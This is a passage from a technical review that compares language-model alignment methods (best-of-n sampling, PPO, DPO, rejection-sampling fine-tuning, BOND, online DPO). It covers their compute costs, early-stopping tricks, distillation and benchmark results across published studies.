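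questions to break even = (20 × 61,000) / 62 ≈ 19,700

After about 19,700 questions, best-of-16 has used more operations than one PPO training run. A service that answers a million questions a day reaches that number in 28 minutes.

For other values of n, the divisor is 4n − 2. The DPO row in the table subtracts the compute used to train a reward model, which best-of-n needs and DPO does not.

| Training run | Break-even with best-of-4 | With best-of-16 | With best-of-64 |
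|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, one epoch | 87,000 questions | 20,000 | 4,800 |
| DPO, three epochs | 157,000 | 35,000 | 8,600 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, one round, n = 16 | 305,000 | 69,000 | 17,000 |

The calculation assumes that all models have 13 billion parameters, that every prompt and answer has 512 tokens, and that training doesn't change the length of the answers. It also counts the prompt again for each of the 16 answers. If the policy and the reward model each process the prompt only once per question, best-of-16 needs less compute and the break-even point with PPO rises to about 38,000 questions.

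Counting operations also underestimates the processor time PPO needs, because it ignores the time processors sit idle during generation. The three-day PPO run by Ivison and colleagues used less than 0.7% of its hardware's peak speed. If the same hardware reached 10% of its peak when answering users, each training operation would take more than 14 times as much processor time as a serving operation. The break-even point would then be above 280,000 questions, or about seven hours of traffic at a million questions a day.

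Developers also often repeat the optimisation to test different settings, as Amini and colleagues mention, and ten runs would multiply the break-even point by ten. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) adds that a trained model needs retraining whenever preferences change, while best-of-n needs only a new reward model. A company that changes its guidelines every month should compare the cost of a training run with the extra cost of using best-of-n for a month of traffic.

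The break-even point also assumes that both methods give equally good answers. Sun and colleagues write that best-of-n may need 1,000 to 60,000 samples to compete with the best trained models. With n = 1,000, best-of-n would use more operations than the PPO run after about 300 questions. Best-of-n therefore makes the most sense for prototypes, services with little traffic and rules that change often.

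### Stopping weak answers early

A system can use less compute for best-of-n by abandoning answers that start badly. Sun and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to hack into a bank account. A learned reward model scored the beginning of a refusal at 2.92 and the beginning of a helpful reply at −1.88. The refusal still scored higher when both answers were complete, at 8.19 compared with −0.50.

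In one test of how much early stopping could save, a model generated 1,000 answers to one prompt, and each was scored after 256 tokens. Stopping every answer that scored lower at that point than the eventual best answer would have saved about 85% of the tokens without changing the result. In real use, the best answer isn't known in advance, so the cutoff score has to be a guess.

Their method, speculative rejection, uses the GPU's memory limit to decide when to stop answers:

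1. Start far more answers than the GPU could finish, possibly thousands.
2. When the memory is nearly full, score the unfinished answers with the reward model.
3. Stop the lowest-scoring fraction, such as half, and continue with the rest.
4. Repeat until the remaining answers are complete, then return the one with the highest score.

With Llama-3-8B and one of the reward models, speculative rejection on one GPU matched the score of ordinary best-of-n on 16 to 32 GPUs in a similar time. Sun and colleagues also asked GPT-4-Turbo to compare the answers with those from best-of-120, and the table shows the length-corrected win rates.

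| Model | Best-of-480 (4 GPUs) | Best-of-3,840 (32 GPUs) | Speculative rejection (1 GPU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 61.8% | 77.2% | 73.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59.9% | 57.9% | 77.9% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 53.1% | 54.0% | 58.8% |
| Average | 58.3% | 63.0% | 70.0% |

On Mistral-7B, speculative rejection kept most of the gain from best-of-3,840. Its 20-point lead on Llama-3-8B is harder to explain, but it probably doesn't come from considering more answers, because ordinary best-of-n didn't improve with that model between 480 and 3,840 samples. The gain was small for the instruction-tuned model, whose shorter answers allowed fewer rounds of rejection.

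Speculative rejection makes a very large n practical but helps little when n is small. In the 13-billion-parameter example, 16 answers never fill the memory, so the system would not reject any. A service could instead drop the lower-scoring half at a fixed point. Doing this after 128 tokens reduces the number of generated tokens from 8,192 to 5,120, but the reward model then has to score answers twice. The total number of operations falls by only about 4% if the reward model reprocesses the prompt and answer each time, but by about 35% if it stores its intermediate results and processes only the new tokens.

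Another way to save compute is to generate the answers in small batches and stop once one passes a threshold. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) checks the best answer so far after each batch. If no answer passes, the system can return the best one or decline to answer.

Suppose 30% of answers would pass, and the system generates up to four batches of four, stopping once an answer passes. The first batch contains an acceptable answer 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), and the system generates 5.2 answers per question on average. With the timings from the example, each batch takes about 5.8 seconds. The average wait falls only slightly, from 8.4 to 7.6 seconds, and 1.4% of questions need all four batches, which take 23 seconds. Generating answers one at a time can save more compute, but 16 answers in a row would take over a minute. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*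 (2025) studies when to stop generating answers to a single prompt, explicitly trading off cost against quality.

A more drastic approach, described in *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?* (2025), starts 64 answers, stops each after 32 tokens and uses the pattern of active neurons to choose one to finish. For a 512-token answer, this takes 2,528 generated tokens instead of the 32,768 needed to finish all 64. The selection methods performed about as well as taking the most common final answer, but the tests covered mathematics and code. A correct solution may be easier to recognise this way than an answer that people would prefer.

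### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

Distillation moves the extra computation of best-of-n from serving to training. The developer trains the model so that a single answer is about as good as the best of n answers from the original model. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is the simplest version, but it doesn't use the losing answers.

BoNBoN, the method of Gui and colleagues, also learns from the worst answer. It combines the imitation loss on the best of eight answers with an IPO-style loss on the best and the worst. Normally, the developer has to choose how far the second loss should separate the two answers. For best-of-n, the distance follows from the weight n uⁿ⁻¹ that it gives an answer at percentile u. Relative to the worst answer, the log-probability of the best one therefore rises by

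(n − 1) × (ln u of the best − ln u of the worst)

The average of ln u is −1/n for the best answer and −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) for the worst. The average rise is therefore

(n − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

which is 18.2 nats for n = 8. The loss penalises any deviation from this target.

On a dialogue task, the BoNBoN model won about 85% of comparisons with the reference model, as scored by the same learned reward model that ranked the training answers. Best-of-8 sampling wins 89%. The trained model kept about nine tenths of best-of-8's gain over an even 50% win rate, while generating one answer instead of eight. The average length of its answers changed little.

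Variational best-of-n, the method of Amini and colleagues, uses PPO instead. If we replace the reward in the shared objective with ln u and set β to 1/(n − 1), the optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by e^((n − 1) ln u), or uⁿ⁻¹, as best-of-n does. To estimate u, the developer samples answers from the reference model in advance and counts how many score lower. In one experiment, 32 samples per prompt were enough for competitive results and took 10 minutes to generate on one GPU. Since n appears only in β, imitating best-of-100 takes no more compute than imitating best-of-10.

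The logarithm makes this reward much more sensitive to bad answers than to good ones. Moving an answer from the 1st percentile to the median raises ln u by 3.9, while moving it from the median to the 99th percentile raises it by only 0.7.

Amini and colleagues first tested variational best-of-n on positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward model. They trained models at many settings and looked for those that no other trained model beat on both win rate and KL divergence. Variational best-of-n produced 50% of these models, DPO 42%, and PPO and BoNBoN 4% each. When they used average reward instead of win rate, variational best-of-n again produced 50%, DPO 10%, PPO 33% and BoNBoN 7%. Real best-of-n still did better than all of them.

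On summaries of Reddit posts, with n = 100 and a separate learned reward model as the judge, variational best-of-n again came closest to real best-of-n. It clearly beat ordinary PPO at low sampling temperatures and matched it at high ones. In one published example, the summary from the supervised model scored 3.1, compared with 4.6 for PPO, 6.8 for variational best-of-n and 9.2 for real best-of-n. In another, sampled at a lower temperature, variational best-of-n scored slightly higher than real best-of-n, so single examples are weak evidence of how much quality is lost on average.

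*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) combines imitation of best-of-n winners with a policy-gradient loss. In its practical version, the policy repeatedly learns to imitate the better of two samples from an "anchor", a moving average of the policy's recent weights. Because the anchor improves along with the policy, the developer doesn't have to choose a large n in advance. In a summarisation test with a learned reward model, versions with a fixed n of 4, 8 or 16 levelled off early, while the repeated version kept improving.

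Each training step needs only three answers per prompt, one from the policy and two from the anchor. The policy's answer gets a reward of −ln 16 if it scores below both anchor answers, and 0 otherwise. An answer at the anchor's median scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −(ln 16)/4 = −0.69. This equals ln 0.5, the correct average reward for a median answer, and the rule produces it without estimating u.

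On Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, BOND reached a higher reward at a given KL divergence than REINFORCE did with any of four penalty strengths. Google used BOND to train Gemma 1.1 and several related models. Sessa and colleagues compared the Gemma models with other trained models, so these results don't show how much of best-of-n's quality the Gemma models kept.

*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes a different approach, which keeps best-of-n and trains the model specifically for it. The loss applies to the answer best-of-n selects, so the model learns to mix its best answers with more varied ones. The service still has to generate extra answers, but it could reach the same quality with a smaller n.

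## Which method gave the best answers when they were compared directly?

No method won every comparison. PPO beat DPO in the two most detailed tests, but in one of them its average lead was less than a percentage point. Best-of-n beat PPO in some tests and lost in others. One round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning often kept only part of the gain from best-of-n.

### Best-of-n and PPO in the early comparisons

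In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", with references. They fine-tuned it on about 6,000 human demonstrations and trained a reward model on about 16,000 comparisons between answers. They used this reward model for both PPO and best-of-n. People preferred the best-of-64 answers to the fine-tuned model's 68% of the time, and the PPO model's answers to the fine-tuned model's 58% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these figures imply that best-of-64 would beat PPO in about 61% of direct comparisons.

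Best-of-64 used far more compute per question than PPO. It made 64 attempts, each with its own searches, so the final answer could be chosen after it was clear which websites had been useful. Nakano and colleagues also point out that most of the reward model's training data came from the fine-tuned model and from best-of-n. Its scores may therefore have been less reliable for the PPO model's answers. Applying best-of-n to the PPO model added little to best-of-n alone, possibly because both methods exploit the same scores and PPO makes the answers less varied.

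In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) found that PPO gave the best answers. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on 10,000 examples and collected preferences between its answers to another 10,000 instructions. They then compared each method's answers to 805 test instructions with those of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model. They used both crowdworkers and cheaper simulated judges, built from 13 prompts to language models. In each column of the table, the models were trained on preferences from the same kind of judge that later evaluated them.

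| Method | Win rate, human judges | Win rate, simulated judges |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 55.1% | 46.8% |
| DPO | Not tested | 46.8% |
| Best-of-n | 50.7% | 45.0% |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 45.7% | 41.9% |
| SFT | 44.3% | 36.7% |

PPO and best-of-n both relied on a learned reward model. PPO led by 4.4 points with human judges, but that is only about 1.8 times the standard error, so the lead could be partly luck. The value of n is also unclear, because the paper labels the human result best-of-1,024 in one table and best-of-16 in another.

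Length may explain part of the gains, because the crowdworkers preferred longer answers. The fine-tuned model's answers averaged 278 characters, compared with 570 for best-of-16 and 637 for PPO. The crowdworkers even gave the 7-billion-parameter PPO model a higher win rate than ChatGPT's 52.9%. Dubois and colleagues think this happened because they had told ChatGPT to stay under 1,000 characters.

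### PPO against DPO on dialogue and code

Xu and colleagues, who proved that DPO can reach solutions that PPO can't, also tested the two methods in practice. For dialogue, they trained Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF, a set of about 170,000 comparisons between assistant answers. PPO used a learned reward model. They also tested iterative DPO, in which the model generates its own answers and the reward model labels them. GPT-4 judged the results:

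| Comparison | PPO wins | Tie | PPO loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO against DPO | 42% | 28% | 30% |
| PPO against iterative DPO | 36% | 36% | 28% |

If a tie counts as half a win, PPO's win rates are 56% and 54%. The first would be two standard errors above 50% with about 200 comparisons, and the second with about 400.

The difference was clearer on SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels answers for both safety and helpfulness. PPO and iterative DPO were about equally safe, giving safe answers 99.5% and 99.9% of the time, compared with 95.8% for DPO. But on a learned measure of helpfulness, PPO scored +1.69, while iterative DPO and DPO scored −2.96 and −2.86, slightly below the SFT model's −2.12.

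For code, the training signal came from running each program on test cases. PPO received a reward of 10 if a program passed all of them and 0 otherwise. Iterative DPO sampled five programs per problem and used the same tests to label each one correct or incorrect. APPS is a set of programming problems, and the table gives the share of its introductory problems that at least one of five programs solved.

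| Code Llama model | SFT | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| 13 billion parameters | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| 34 billion parameters | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |

PPO did not improve the smallest model, and iterative DPO made all three models worse. The 34-billion-parameter model solved 9.1% of competition-level problems after PPO, compared with 3.9% after SFT and 3.7% after iterative DPO.

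Xu and colleagues may have hurt iterative DPO's results by using a correct solution from the dataset as the preferred answer when all five sampled programs failed. On the hardest problems, the model was therefore learning from programs it might never have written itself.

On CodeContests, a harder set of competition problems, PPO solved 22.4%, SFT 15.2%, iterative DPO 3.2% and ordinary DPO none. The DPO model produced meaningless fragments of code after one epoch on the dataset's correct and incorrect programs. Its score of zero suggests that training failed, so it is weak evidence of how a working DPO run would compare with PPO.

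### How PPO's settings can reverse the ranking

Xu and colleagues also measured how much PPO's result depends on its settings. They started with a batch size of 64 and added advantage normalisation, then larger batches, and then a reference model that slowly followed the policy instead of staying frozen. This last change was meant to keep the KL penalty from tying the policy so closely to its starting point.

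| Version | APPS introductory problems, 34B model (verifier) | HH-RLHF score, 7B model (learned reward model) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% | 0.532 |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 0.678 |
| PPO, batch size 64 | 18.0% | 0.706 |
| With advantage normalisation | 38.1% | 0.716 |
| With larger batches as well | 42.3% | 0.716 |
| With a moving reference model as well | 44.4% | 0.718 |

The HH-RLHF scores come from a separate reward model that played no part in training.

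On code, the first version of PPO scored 16 points below iterative DPO, but well-tuned PPO scored 10 points above it. Adding advantage normalisation to the first version still left it no better than SFT. A comparison that PPO lost is therefore weak evidence against it unless the researchers show they tuned it well.

On dialogue, however, the same changes made little difference, and even the weakest PPO version scored higher than iterative DPO. The ablation therefore gives less reason to dismiss results in which PPO lost on dialogue or summaries.

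Ahmadian and colleagues compared RLOO, rejection-sampling fine-tuning and PPO, using learned reward models, on three combinations of model and dataset. RLOO with four answers per prompt won 61.9% of comparisons on average, and rejection-sampling fine-tuning won 59.5%. RLOO led PPO by 10.3, 14.5 and 32.1 points on the three combinations, so PPO averaged about 43%. They had tested PPO with several values of λ and with clipping removed, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. But RLOO and PPO pursue the same objective, so a 32-point gap still suggests that something specific to this PPO setup went wrong.

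DPO's results also depend on the model it starts from and the pairs it trains on. When Xu and colleagues ran DPO on SafeRLHF from a model fine-tuned on general instructions, 55.4% of the trained model's answers were safe. Fine-tuning the starting model on safe answers before DPO raised the share to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both answers had the same safety label then raised it to 95.8%. PPO reached 99.5% from the original model without either step.

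### Cases where DPO came out ahead

*MA-RLHF* (2024) compares DPO with PPO on a smaller model, Gemma-2B. DPO did worse on summaries of Reddit posts but better on HH-RLHF, the dataset on which PPO had won with Llama-2-7B. The ranking can therefore change between models even on the same dataset.

*Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a narrower test, in which a language model proposed plans, another system carried them out, and the execution scores were used to train the planner. Training with DPO gave a success rate of 21%, compared with 18% for GRPO, and left 166 instructions unsolved instead of 175. The paper attributes the difference to rewards that vary in size between instructions, which should not affect DPO because it ranks plans for the same instruction. But GRPO already rescales rewards within each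 instruction, so this explanation is incomplete. The gap of nine instructions could also be due to chance.

### PPO and DPO across five datasets

The broadest comparison is by Ivison and colleagues. They trained copies of Tülu 2 13B, an open model based on Llama 2, with either DPO or PPO on each of five preference datasets. PPO used a learned reward model. The researchers tested the models on 11 benchmarks in six categories. The table shows PPO's score minus DPO's, in percentage points, for the four categories with the largest average differences.

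| | StackExchange | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Nectar | UltraFeedback | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | +4.0 | +0.5 | +1.7 | +6.6 | +1.8 | +2.9 |
| Safety | +0.6 | +12.1 | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.1 | +2.3 |
| Reasoning | 0.0 | −1.0 | +1.0 | +5.4 | +1.1 | +1.3 |
| Truthfulness | −2.0 | −2.7 | −2.0 | −8.0 | +2.2 | −2.5 |
| All six categories | +0.6 | +1.2 | +0.1 | +0.3 | +1.2 | +0.7 |

PPO had a higher overall average than DPO on all five datasets, but coding was the only category in which it scored higher every time. Its advantage in safety comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, where volunteers often preferred toxic answers. Training on that dataset lowered the model's safety score from 91.8 to 79.4 with PPO and to 67.3 with DPO. On the other four datasets, PPO's safety score was on average 0.2 points lower than DPO's.

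PPO's gain in reasoning may come partly from a change in style. The PPO models were much more likely than the DPO models to write out their steps when given a math problem, even when they were shown no examples of this.

PPO's average lead of 0.7 points over DPO is close to the variation between runs. Ivison and colleagues report a score of 62.2 for PPO on UltraFeedback in their main comparison, but 61.7 for the same setup in a test of training speed. Using the lower score reduces PPO's lead on that dataset from 1.2 points to 0.7. PPO won all five comparisons, so it probably has some advantage, but the size of that advantage is uncertain.

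The choice of data mattered far more than the choice between DPO and PPO. Across 14 datasets, the average score after DPO ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, while the SFT model scored 56.8. The top DPO score came from training on UltraFeedback, and it was higher than PPO's score on any of the other four datasets in the comparison. A developer with mediocre preference data would therefore gain more from replacing the data than from switching from DPO to PPO.

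The preference labels seem to matter more than the quality of the answers. Ivison and colleagues built three sets of pairs from UltraFeedback, using answers from strong, middling and weak models. After DPO on each set, the average scores were 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5 respectively.

### Best-of-16 and PPO with the same reward model

Ivison and colleagues also used each of four learned reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from the SFT model and, in a separate test, to supply the rewards for PPO. The policy had 13 billion parameters throughout, and the sizes in the table refer to the reward models. The "mixed" reward models were trained on several datasets, including UltraFeedback.

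| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-16 | GSM8K, PPO | AlpacaEval 2, best-of-16 | AlpacaEval 2, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 60.5% | 53.0% | 20.5% | 26.1% |
| 13B, mixed | 60.5% | 51.0% | 22.3% | 25.7% |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 67.0% | 58.0% | 22.4% | 26.7% |
| 70B, mixed | 67.5% | 51.5% | 19.0% | 31.6% |

GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and its two columns give the share of correct final answers. AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 to compare answers with those of a strong baseline model, and its two columns give win rates corrected for answer length. The SFT model scored 46.0% on GSM8K and 5.0% on AlpacaEval 2. The other published results can't be compared fairly, because the best-of-16 coding scores are for one program per problem while the PPO scores allow ten attempts, and the overall averages cover different sets of benchmarks.

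Best-of-16 beat PPO at mathematics with all four reward models, by 7.5 to 16 points. This is probably partly because best-of-16 uses the reward model to score answers to the test question, while PPO trains the policy on other prompts and relies on it to generalise. When Ivison and colleagues trained PPO on prompts from the GSM8K training set, the best model reached 62%, much closer to best-of-16 but still behind it. The reward model could evidently be used to pick out correct solutions that the policy did not produce reliably after PPO training.

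On AlpacaEval 2, PPO won with all four reward models. PPO can change the model's style much more than best-of-16, which can only select from the SFT model's answers. The benchmark may also favour PPO, because GPT-4 both judges the answers and labelled the UltraFeedback pairs. Reducing the KL penalty, which lets PPO optimise harder for GPT-4's preferences, raised the AlpacaEval 2 score further but lowered the GSM8K score.

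Better reward models also helped best-of-16 more than PPO. On the benchmarks that require long answers, replacing the 13-billion-parameter UltraFeedback reward model with the 70-billion-parameter one raised best-of-16's average gain over SFT from 5.8 to 10.3 points. The same change raised PPO's average on all the benchmarks by only 0.6 points.

### Fine-tuning on the best answers

In the human evaluation by Dubois and colleagues, best-of-n raised the SFT model's win rate by 6.4 points, while fine-tuning on best-of-n answers raised it by 1.4, less than one standard error. With simulated judges, the gains were larger, at 8.3 and 5.2 points.

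In *RS-DPO*, Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024) compared rejection-sampling fine-tuning with PPO and DPO, starting from Llama-2-7B after supervised fine-tuning. For rejection sampling, they generated 16 answers per prompt and trained once on the best one. They also tested their own hybrid, RS-DPO, which forms pairs from the same 16 answers, keeps the pairs whose rewards differ enough and trains on them with DPO.

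All the reward scores came from learned models. The broad reward model was trained on several preference datasets, and the narrow one only on the WebGPT comparisons. Each cell gives the score out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, followed by the win rate on 300 questions from AlpacaEval. GPT-4 judged both. Ordinary DPO uses no reward model, so its two WebGPT results are the same.

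| Method | HH-RLHF data, broad reward model | WebGPT data, broad reward model | WebGPT data, narrow reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.12, 60.2% | 5.12, 60.2% | 5.12, 60.2% |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 4.84, 60.2% | 5.23, 71.0% | 5.15, 68.2% |
| DPO on the original pairs | 5.26, 65.3% | 5.14, 65.6% | 5.14, 65.6% |
| PPO | 5.22, 69.2% | 5.11, 69.8% | 4.95, 65.2% |
| RS-DPO, threshold 0.85 | 5.49, 74.2% | 5.35, 74.9% | 5.24, 72.3% |

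Rejection-sampling fine-tuning did worst on the HH-RLHF data, where it did not improve the win rate and scored lower than SFT on MT-Bench. On the WebGPT data, its win rate was higher than PPO's with both reward models. The standard errors of these win rates are about 2.7 points, so PPO's nine-point lead on HH-RLHF is probably real, but its deficits of 1.2 and 3.0 points on WebGPT could be noise.

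PPO also had far fewer answers to learn from. It trained on about 10,000 to 13,000 answers (150 to 200 steps with a batch size of 64), while rejection-sampling fine-tuning and RS-DPO chose from about 165,000 on the HH-RLHF prompts. To fit PPO into memory, Khaki and colleagues stored the policy and reward model at 8-bit precision and trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA). DPO also used LoRA, but not the lower precision. Their results are therefore better evidence of which method works best on eight 40 GB GPUs than of how well PPO can perform.

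A more tightly controlled test supports reinforcement learning when the reward comes from a verifier. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning on a synthetic counting task, using the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Base. Both methods used the same prompts and verifier, and the researchers set their hypotheses and success criterion before training.

GRPO beat rejection-sampling fine-tuning by 10.9 percentage points on a curated set of prompts. In follow-up tests with equal numbers of sampled answers, it led by 8.4 points on easy prompts and 9.2 on prompts of mixed difficulty. Running three rounds of rejection-sampling fine-tuning instead of one narrowed the 10.9-point gap by 3.2 points. Better prompts did not close the gap either. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning scored 2.7 points lower on the curated prompts than on the full mixed set, contrary to the researchers'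 prediction.

The gap is much larger than most gaps between PPO and DPO, and each result is based on three training runs. But the task has exact answers and comes from a single synthetic family, so the gap may be a different size when people judge the answers.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison requires **equal tuning** of PPO and the baseline. Nakano and colleagues at first saw a much larger gap between PPO and their fine-tuned baseline, but tuning the baseline's number of epochs and sampling temperature closed much of it. Ivison and colleagues tried several strengths of PPO's KL penalty, but for DPO they used settings from earlier work that had done well in pilot runs. The average lead was 0.7 points, so even a small difference in tuning could matter.

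Few comparisons give each method **equal compute**. Ivison and colleagues gave PPO and DPO the same labelled data but did not try to match their compute, and PPO took about nine times as long. A developer who chose DPO could use the time saved to try more datasets or train a larger model. For best-of-n, a fair test would fix the compute per question. Nakano and colleagues did this for different model sizes and found that a moderate n was most efficient: 4 samples for a 760-million-parameter model, 16 for 13 billion and 64 for 175 billion. They did not include PPO in that analysis.

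**The choice of judge** can change how the methods rank. In one experiment, Dubois and colleagues used a single GPT-4 prompt for both the training labels and the final verdicts. Best-of-1,024 came out far ahead of PPO, but human judges did not agree with that result. The single prompt gave much more consistent labels than people do, so the reward model was easier to train and selecting the top-scoring answer from so many did less harm. Checking GPT-4 against people on individual answers would not have revealed the problem, because it matched the human majority 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another person.

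Detecting small differences requires **many questions**. A win rate near 50% on 805 questions has a standard error of about 1.8 points. If two methods' true win rates differ by two points, each method needs about 5,000 questions for the gap to be twice its standard error, although testing both on the same questions usually reduces this number. More questions don't reduce the uncertainty caused by variation between training runs. Measuring that variation requires training each model several times.

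**The starting model** also affects the result. Most of these comparisons used models from 2023 or earlier with at most 34 billion parameters. On the introductory APPS problems, PPO helped larger models but not the smallest one.

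## Is the gap due to the algorithm or to fresh samples?

PPO differs from standard DPO in its loss and in training on answers the current policy has just written instead of a fixed dataset. When PPO wins a comparison, either difference could be the reason. Online DPO helps separate them because it keeps DPO's loss but uses fresh answers. In the most direct test so far, fresh answers mattered more than the loss.

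### How online DPO works

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, replaced DPO's fixed dataset with a loop of three steps:

1. Sample two answers to a prompt from the current policy.
2. Ask another language model which answer is better.
3. Update the policy on this pair with the DPO loss.

The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) notes that the same loop works with other losses, such as IPO. A reward model or a verifier can also supply the labels.

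Semi-online DPO generates answers with a copy of the policy and updates that copy's weights every s training steps. Training is fully online when s = 1 and offline when the copy never changes.

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates who wrote the answers from whether the dataset is fixed. The word "offline" can hide this important difference, because a fixed dataset may come from unrelated models or from the starting model itself.

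### Fresh answers mattered more than the loss

Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with offline, semi-online and online DPO, and with GRPO. Offline DPO used answers generated by the starting model, and every method used the same source of scores.

The instruction-following experiments used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and a learned reward model to score the answers. DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt. For mathematics, a verifier compared each final answer with the known one, and DPO trained on a random correct answer and a random incorrect one.

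| Method | AlpacaEval 2 (reward model) | Arena-Hard (reward model) | Math500 (verifier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | Unstable | Unstable | 58.9 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 81.6 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | 78.7 | 49.8 | Not reported |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 50.4 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 54.3 | 58.1 |

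The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-corrected win rates judged by GPT-4. Arena-Hard is another set of user prompts, judged here by GPT-4o. The Math500 figures are the share of correct answers.

We can read the effect of each change from the table:

| Change | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh answers (offline DPO → online DPO) | +29.9 | +12.2 | +5.0 |
| Different loss (online DPO → GRPO) | −7.9 | +3.9 | −0.6 |

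Fresh answers helped on all three benchmarks, but which loss did better varied by benchmark. In mathematics, neither pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one nor adding the GRPO loss to the DPO loss substantially changed the results.

The answers did not have to be completely fresh. When the weights of the model writing them were updated every 10 training steps (s = 10), or every 320 instruction prompts, it kept 95% of online DPO's lead over offline DPO on AlpacaEval 2. On Arena-Hard it kept only 39%, and keeping 95% required s = 5. In mathematics, even s = 100 did not reduce performance. In instruction following, training became unstable at s = 100, possibly because there were so few prompts that 100 steps went through all of them about three times.

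In the mathematics comparison, online and semi-online DPO also updated the reference model during training, while offline DPO kept it frozen, so the gap may not be due to fresh samples alone. Without these updates, online DPO's answers could shrink until accuracy fell. Short answers were more often correct early in training, so the preference pairs favored them. The instruction-following comparison avoids this problem because every run kept the reference model frozen.

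The experiment also used GRPO instead of PPO, so it doesn't show what a value model would add. Xu and colleagues found that PPO still beat iterative DPO, narrowly on dialogue and clearly on code. In the GRPO experiment, the gains in instruction following did not carry over to mathematics. The online DPO model trained on WildChat scored 35.0% on Math500, compared with 47.4% for the starting model.

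### Why fixed answers fall behind

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested several explanations for the gap. They trained 770-million-parameter policies online and offline, using the IPO loss for both. An 11-billion-parameter preference model stood in for human judges and labelled the original pairs. Offline training used these pairs directly, while online training used a smaller preference model trained on the same pairs.

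Tang and colleagues found that online training reached a higher peak win rate than offline training on all four datasets and generally did better at the same KL divergence. The gap was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations. Better tuning of the online method doesn't explain the gap, because they tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training.

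They first asked whether online training does better because it sees a wider range of answers. To test this, they saved every pair from an online run as an offline dataset. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, since the policy receives the same updates. When they shuffled the pairs, most of the advantage disappeared, except on Chatbot Arena. The policy had seen the same answers, but no longer when it was likely to write them. Light shuffling did not hurt performance, which fits the results for semi-online DPO.

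Training offline on better answers did not close the gap either. Tang and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from the final online policy, which had a high win rate, and used them to train a new policy offline. The new policy was only slightly better than the SFT model. Offline training worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the SFT model, even though that model was weaker than the online policy.

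When each policy's implicit rewards were used to judge answers, offline policies ranked about 60–70% of the original pairs correctly and online policies about half, yet the online policies wrote better answers. Improvement at ranking existing pairs is therefore a poor guide to whether a policy's own answers have improved.

The results were more mixed when the loss only trained the policy to imitate the better answer in each pair. Online training still won on two of three datasets, but the shuffled online data did about as well as the ordered data. The order may matter most when the loss also lowers the probability of the worse answer, because there is little to gain from suppressing an answer that the policy has already stopped giving.

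The gap between online and offline training narrowed only slowly with larger policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters. On two of three tasks, it narrowed faster when the policies were trained on the shuffled online data, so the order of that data may matter less for large models.

These results suggest that fresh answers help because they reveal the policy's current mistakes. Once the policy starts to give a bad answer, such as C in the earlier DPO example, online DPO can correct it, as PPO can.

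### Is judging easier than writing?

It is still unclear why fresh samples would help, because the reward model learns from the same human choices as offline DPO, and sampling more answers doesn't add new ones. DPO and reward-based training also have the same optimum under ideal conditions. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this result that holds for any number of preference pairs in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

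However, in their experiments on summaries of Reddit posts, the version with a reward model won by 10 to 12 percentage points. The gap stayed about the same when they trained on smaller fractions of the data. They used the DPO loss and the same number of gradient steps for both versions.

Like Shi and colleagues, Swamy and colleagues argue that judging an answer is often easier to learn than writing one. Consider a maze. To judge a route, we only have to check that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall. To produce a route, we have to know which way to turn at each point. Their argument has three steps:

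1. For many tasks, the rule for scoring answers is simpler than the policy that produces the best answers.
2. Neural networks tend to learn simple rules from fewer examples, even when the network is large.
3. The reward model can therefore learn a good rule from the available pairs, and reinforcement learning only has to find a policy that scores well under that rule. Offline DPO has to search among all policies.

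With unlimited preference data, the advantage should disappear, because the pairs would determine the best policy completely.

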